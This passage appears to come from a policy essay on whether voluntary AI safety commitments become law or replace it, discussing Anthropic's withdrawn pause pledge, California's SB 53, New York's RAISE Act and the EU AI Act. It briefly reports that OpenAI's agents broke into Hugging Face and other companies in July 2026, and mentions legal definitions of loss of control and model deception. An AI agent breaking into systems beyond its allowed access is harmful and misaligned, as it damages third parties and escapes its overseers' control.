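High scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI might have tested its models before release anyway, because an embarrassing failure is bad for business. To find out what the promises added, researchers would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or with their own conduct before 2023, and the rubric wasn't designed for either comparison.

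McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment to test whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, affects software engineers' decisions. They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from the control group's.

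The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. It also tested a code by itself, on developers who read it once and answered imaginary dilemmas with no manager to enforce it, no colleague to consult and nothing to lose. The result supports Mittelstadt's argument that principles need institutions around them, but it can't show that a code would still fail in a company that had them.

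Anthropic is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge set out a duty, and people within Anthropic checked whether the company kept it. But Anthropic could rewrite the duty whenever it became too burdensome, and its rivals' progress had made it more so. The episode is strong evidence that voluntary commitments are least reliable when competition is most intense. It doesn't show that the pledge had no effect in the two and a half years before the revision. If Anthropic had not taken its promises seriously, it would have had little reason to revise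 this one in public, where critics were bound to notice.

Seven months later, in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. The pledge provides for stronger checks than the accord does, because evaluators with an employee's access could discover far more than an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides. But it doesn't provide for stronger consequences. Nothing obliges a company to stop when an evaluator objects, and the company could end the arrangement, as Anthropic ended its pause pledge. The evaluators would be most useful if they reported to someone who could impose a penalty large enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

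### Where concern became law

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these concerns into binding rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Duty | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office receives the reports | The attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation |
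| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, test models, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Since August 2026, fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

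For a company with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 1 million dollars, whereas the European maximum is 600 million dollars. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company deciding whether to delay a valuable product might treat the Californian fine as a minor cost, but would find the European one much harder to dismiss.

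California has the best-documented case of voluntary AI safety commitments becoming law. Its legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The legislators therefore made the frameworks compulsory.

The law also kept one of the norm's weaknesses. Each developer writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had put a pause pledge in its framework could legally remove the pledge, much as Anthropic removed its own. But a company can't legally ignore its framework while the framework is in effect, or mislead people about whether it is complying.

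The duty to report under SB 53 also depends on a definition. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so lawyers could dispute whether the company had to report the break-in.

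New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to 30 million dollars for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the fines. Her office said the final version built on California's law, which had itself drawn on company practice.

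Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits, which is why Crowell & Moring single it out among the recent state laws. The companies that signed the accord promised audits at about the same time, but Illinois made audits a legal duty, which a company can't drop by revising its policy.

In Europe, the law came before the detailed norms. The AI Act sets general duties for powerful models, and in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. Much of the code's safety chapter resembles the frameworks companies had already written for themselves. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. A voluntary text can therefore follow a law, as a way to comply with it, as well as precede one.

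### Stepping stone or substitute

Voluntary promises may make a law easier to pass, or they may become a substitute that prevents or weakens one, as Wagner and other critics of ethics washing argue.

SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary commitments can become binding safeguards, because legislators acknowledged taking a practice from companies. The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence that such commitments replace binding safeguards than it might appear. Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, and he did not argue that the companies' promises were enough.

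The best evidence that the accord is replacing binding safeguards comes from the White House. Trump presented it as "tremendous self-policing", and Baker Botts describe the administration as favouring this over sweeping legislation. But Trump opposed such legislation long before the accord existed, so he might have refused a law anyway. Trahan also made the FRONTIER Act stricter after the companies signed. This is some evidence that their promises had not satisfied Congress, though the change may also reflect an election held in the meantime, in which AI mattered to many voters.

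The order of events doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because it fits three different explanations. Companies made promises in 2023, and California passed a law in 2025. The promises may have led to the law, or they may have kept California from passing a stronger one in 2024. The release of ChatGPT may also have alarmed both companies and legislators, with legislators acting two years later because they work more slowly.

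Counting countries could be just as misleading. In this invented example, 20 countries obtained pledges from AI companies and 20 did not.

| | With pledges | Without pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that had a serious incident | 12 of 16 passed a law (75 per cent) | 4 of 4 passed a law (100 per cent) |
| Countries that had none | 0 of 4 passed a law (0 per cent) | 4 of 16 passed a law (25 per cent) |
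| All countries | 12 of 20 passed a law (60 per cent) | 8 of 20 passed a law (40 per cent) |

Among countries that had an incident, those with pledges passed laws less often than those without, by 25 percentage points, and the same is true among countries that had none. The totals in the bottom row misleadingly suggest that pledges help, because countries with pledges passed laws more often overall. This happens because incidents lead to both pledges and laws, and 16 of the 20 countries with pledges had an incident, compared with only four of the others.

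The same difficulty arises in a real case, Anthropic's pause pledge. If promises replace laws, withdrawing a promise should increase demand for a law on the same subject. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and in September members of Congress introduced a bill that would impose a pause. The sequence fits this prediction very well, but OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July, and that alone could explain the bill.

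A fair comparison would hold such events constant, for example by comparing different duties within the same legislature, where every clause of a bill faces the same incidents, election and governor. A researcher could list the duties in each early draft, record which ones companies had already promised to perform, and see which survived. A higher survival rate for promised duties than for others would favour the stepping-stone reading, and a lower rate would favour the substitute reading.

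On a rough first reading of the state laws, companies' promises may have limited what California and New York were willing to require. Both states kept a requirement to publish safety frameworks, a practice companies had already adopted, but New York dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which went well beyond most companies' promises. Legislators could still exceed any such limit, however. California also added protection for employees who report dangers, which was not among the 2023 commitments, and Illinois required audits before the accord's signatories had agreed on a date to hire an auditor.

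Cost is the main rival explanation. Companies tend to promise what is cheap and lobby hardest against what is expensive, so cheap duties would survive even if the promises had no influence on legislators. The researcher would therefore have to compare duties that cost companies about the same, perhaps using lobbying records to gauge how strongly companies objected to each.

The accord also allows a comparison between companies. By February 2027 it should be possible to see whether the six signatories have hired auditors and whether Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended but did not sign, have done the same. If only the signatories have, the promise may have changed what they did, although companies that already planned to hire an auditor would also have been the most willing to sign. In Congress, the most relevant provision would be the FRONTIER Act's audit clause. If a member who had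 supported compulsory audits stopped supporting them because companies were already hiring auditors, that would be the most direct evidence yet that the accord had replaced a law.
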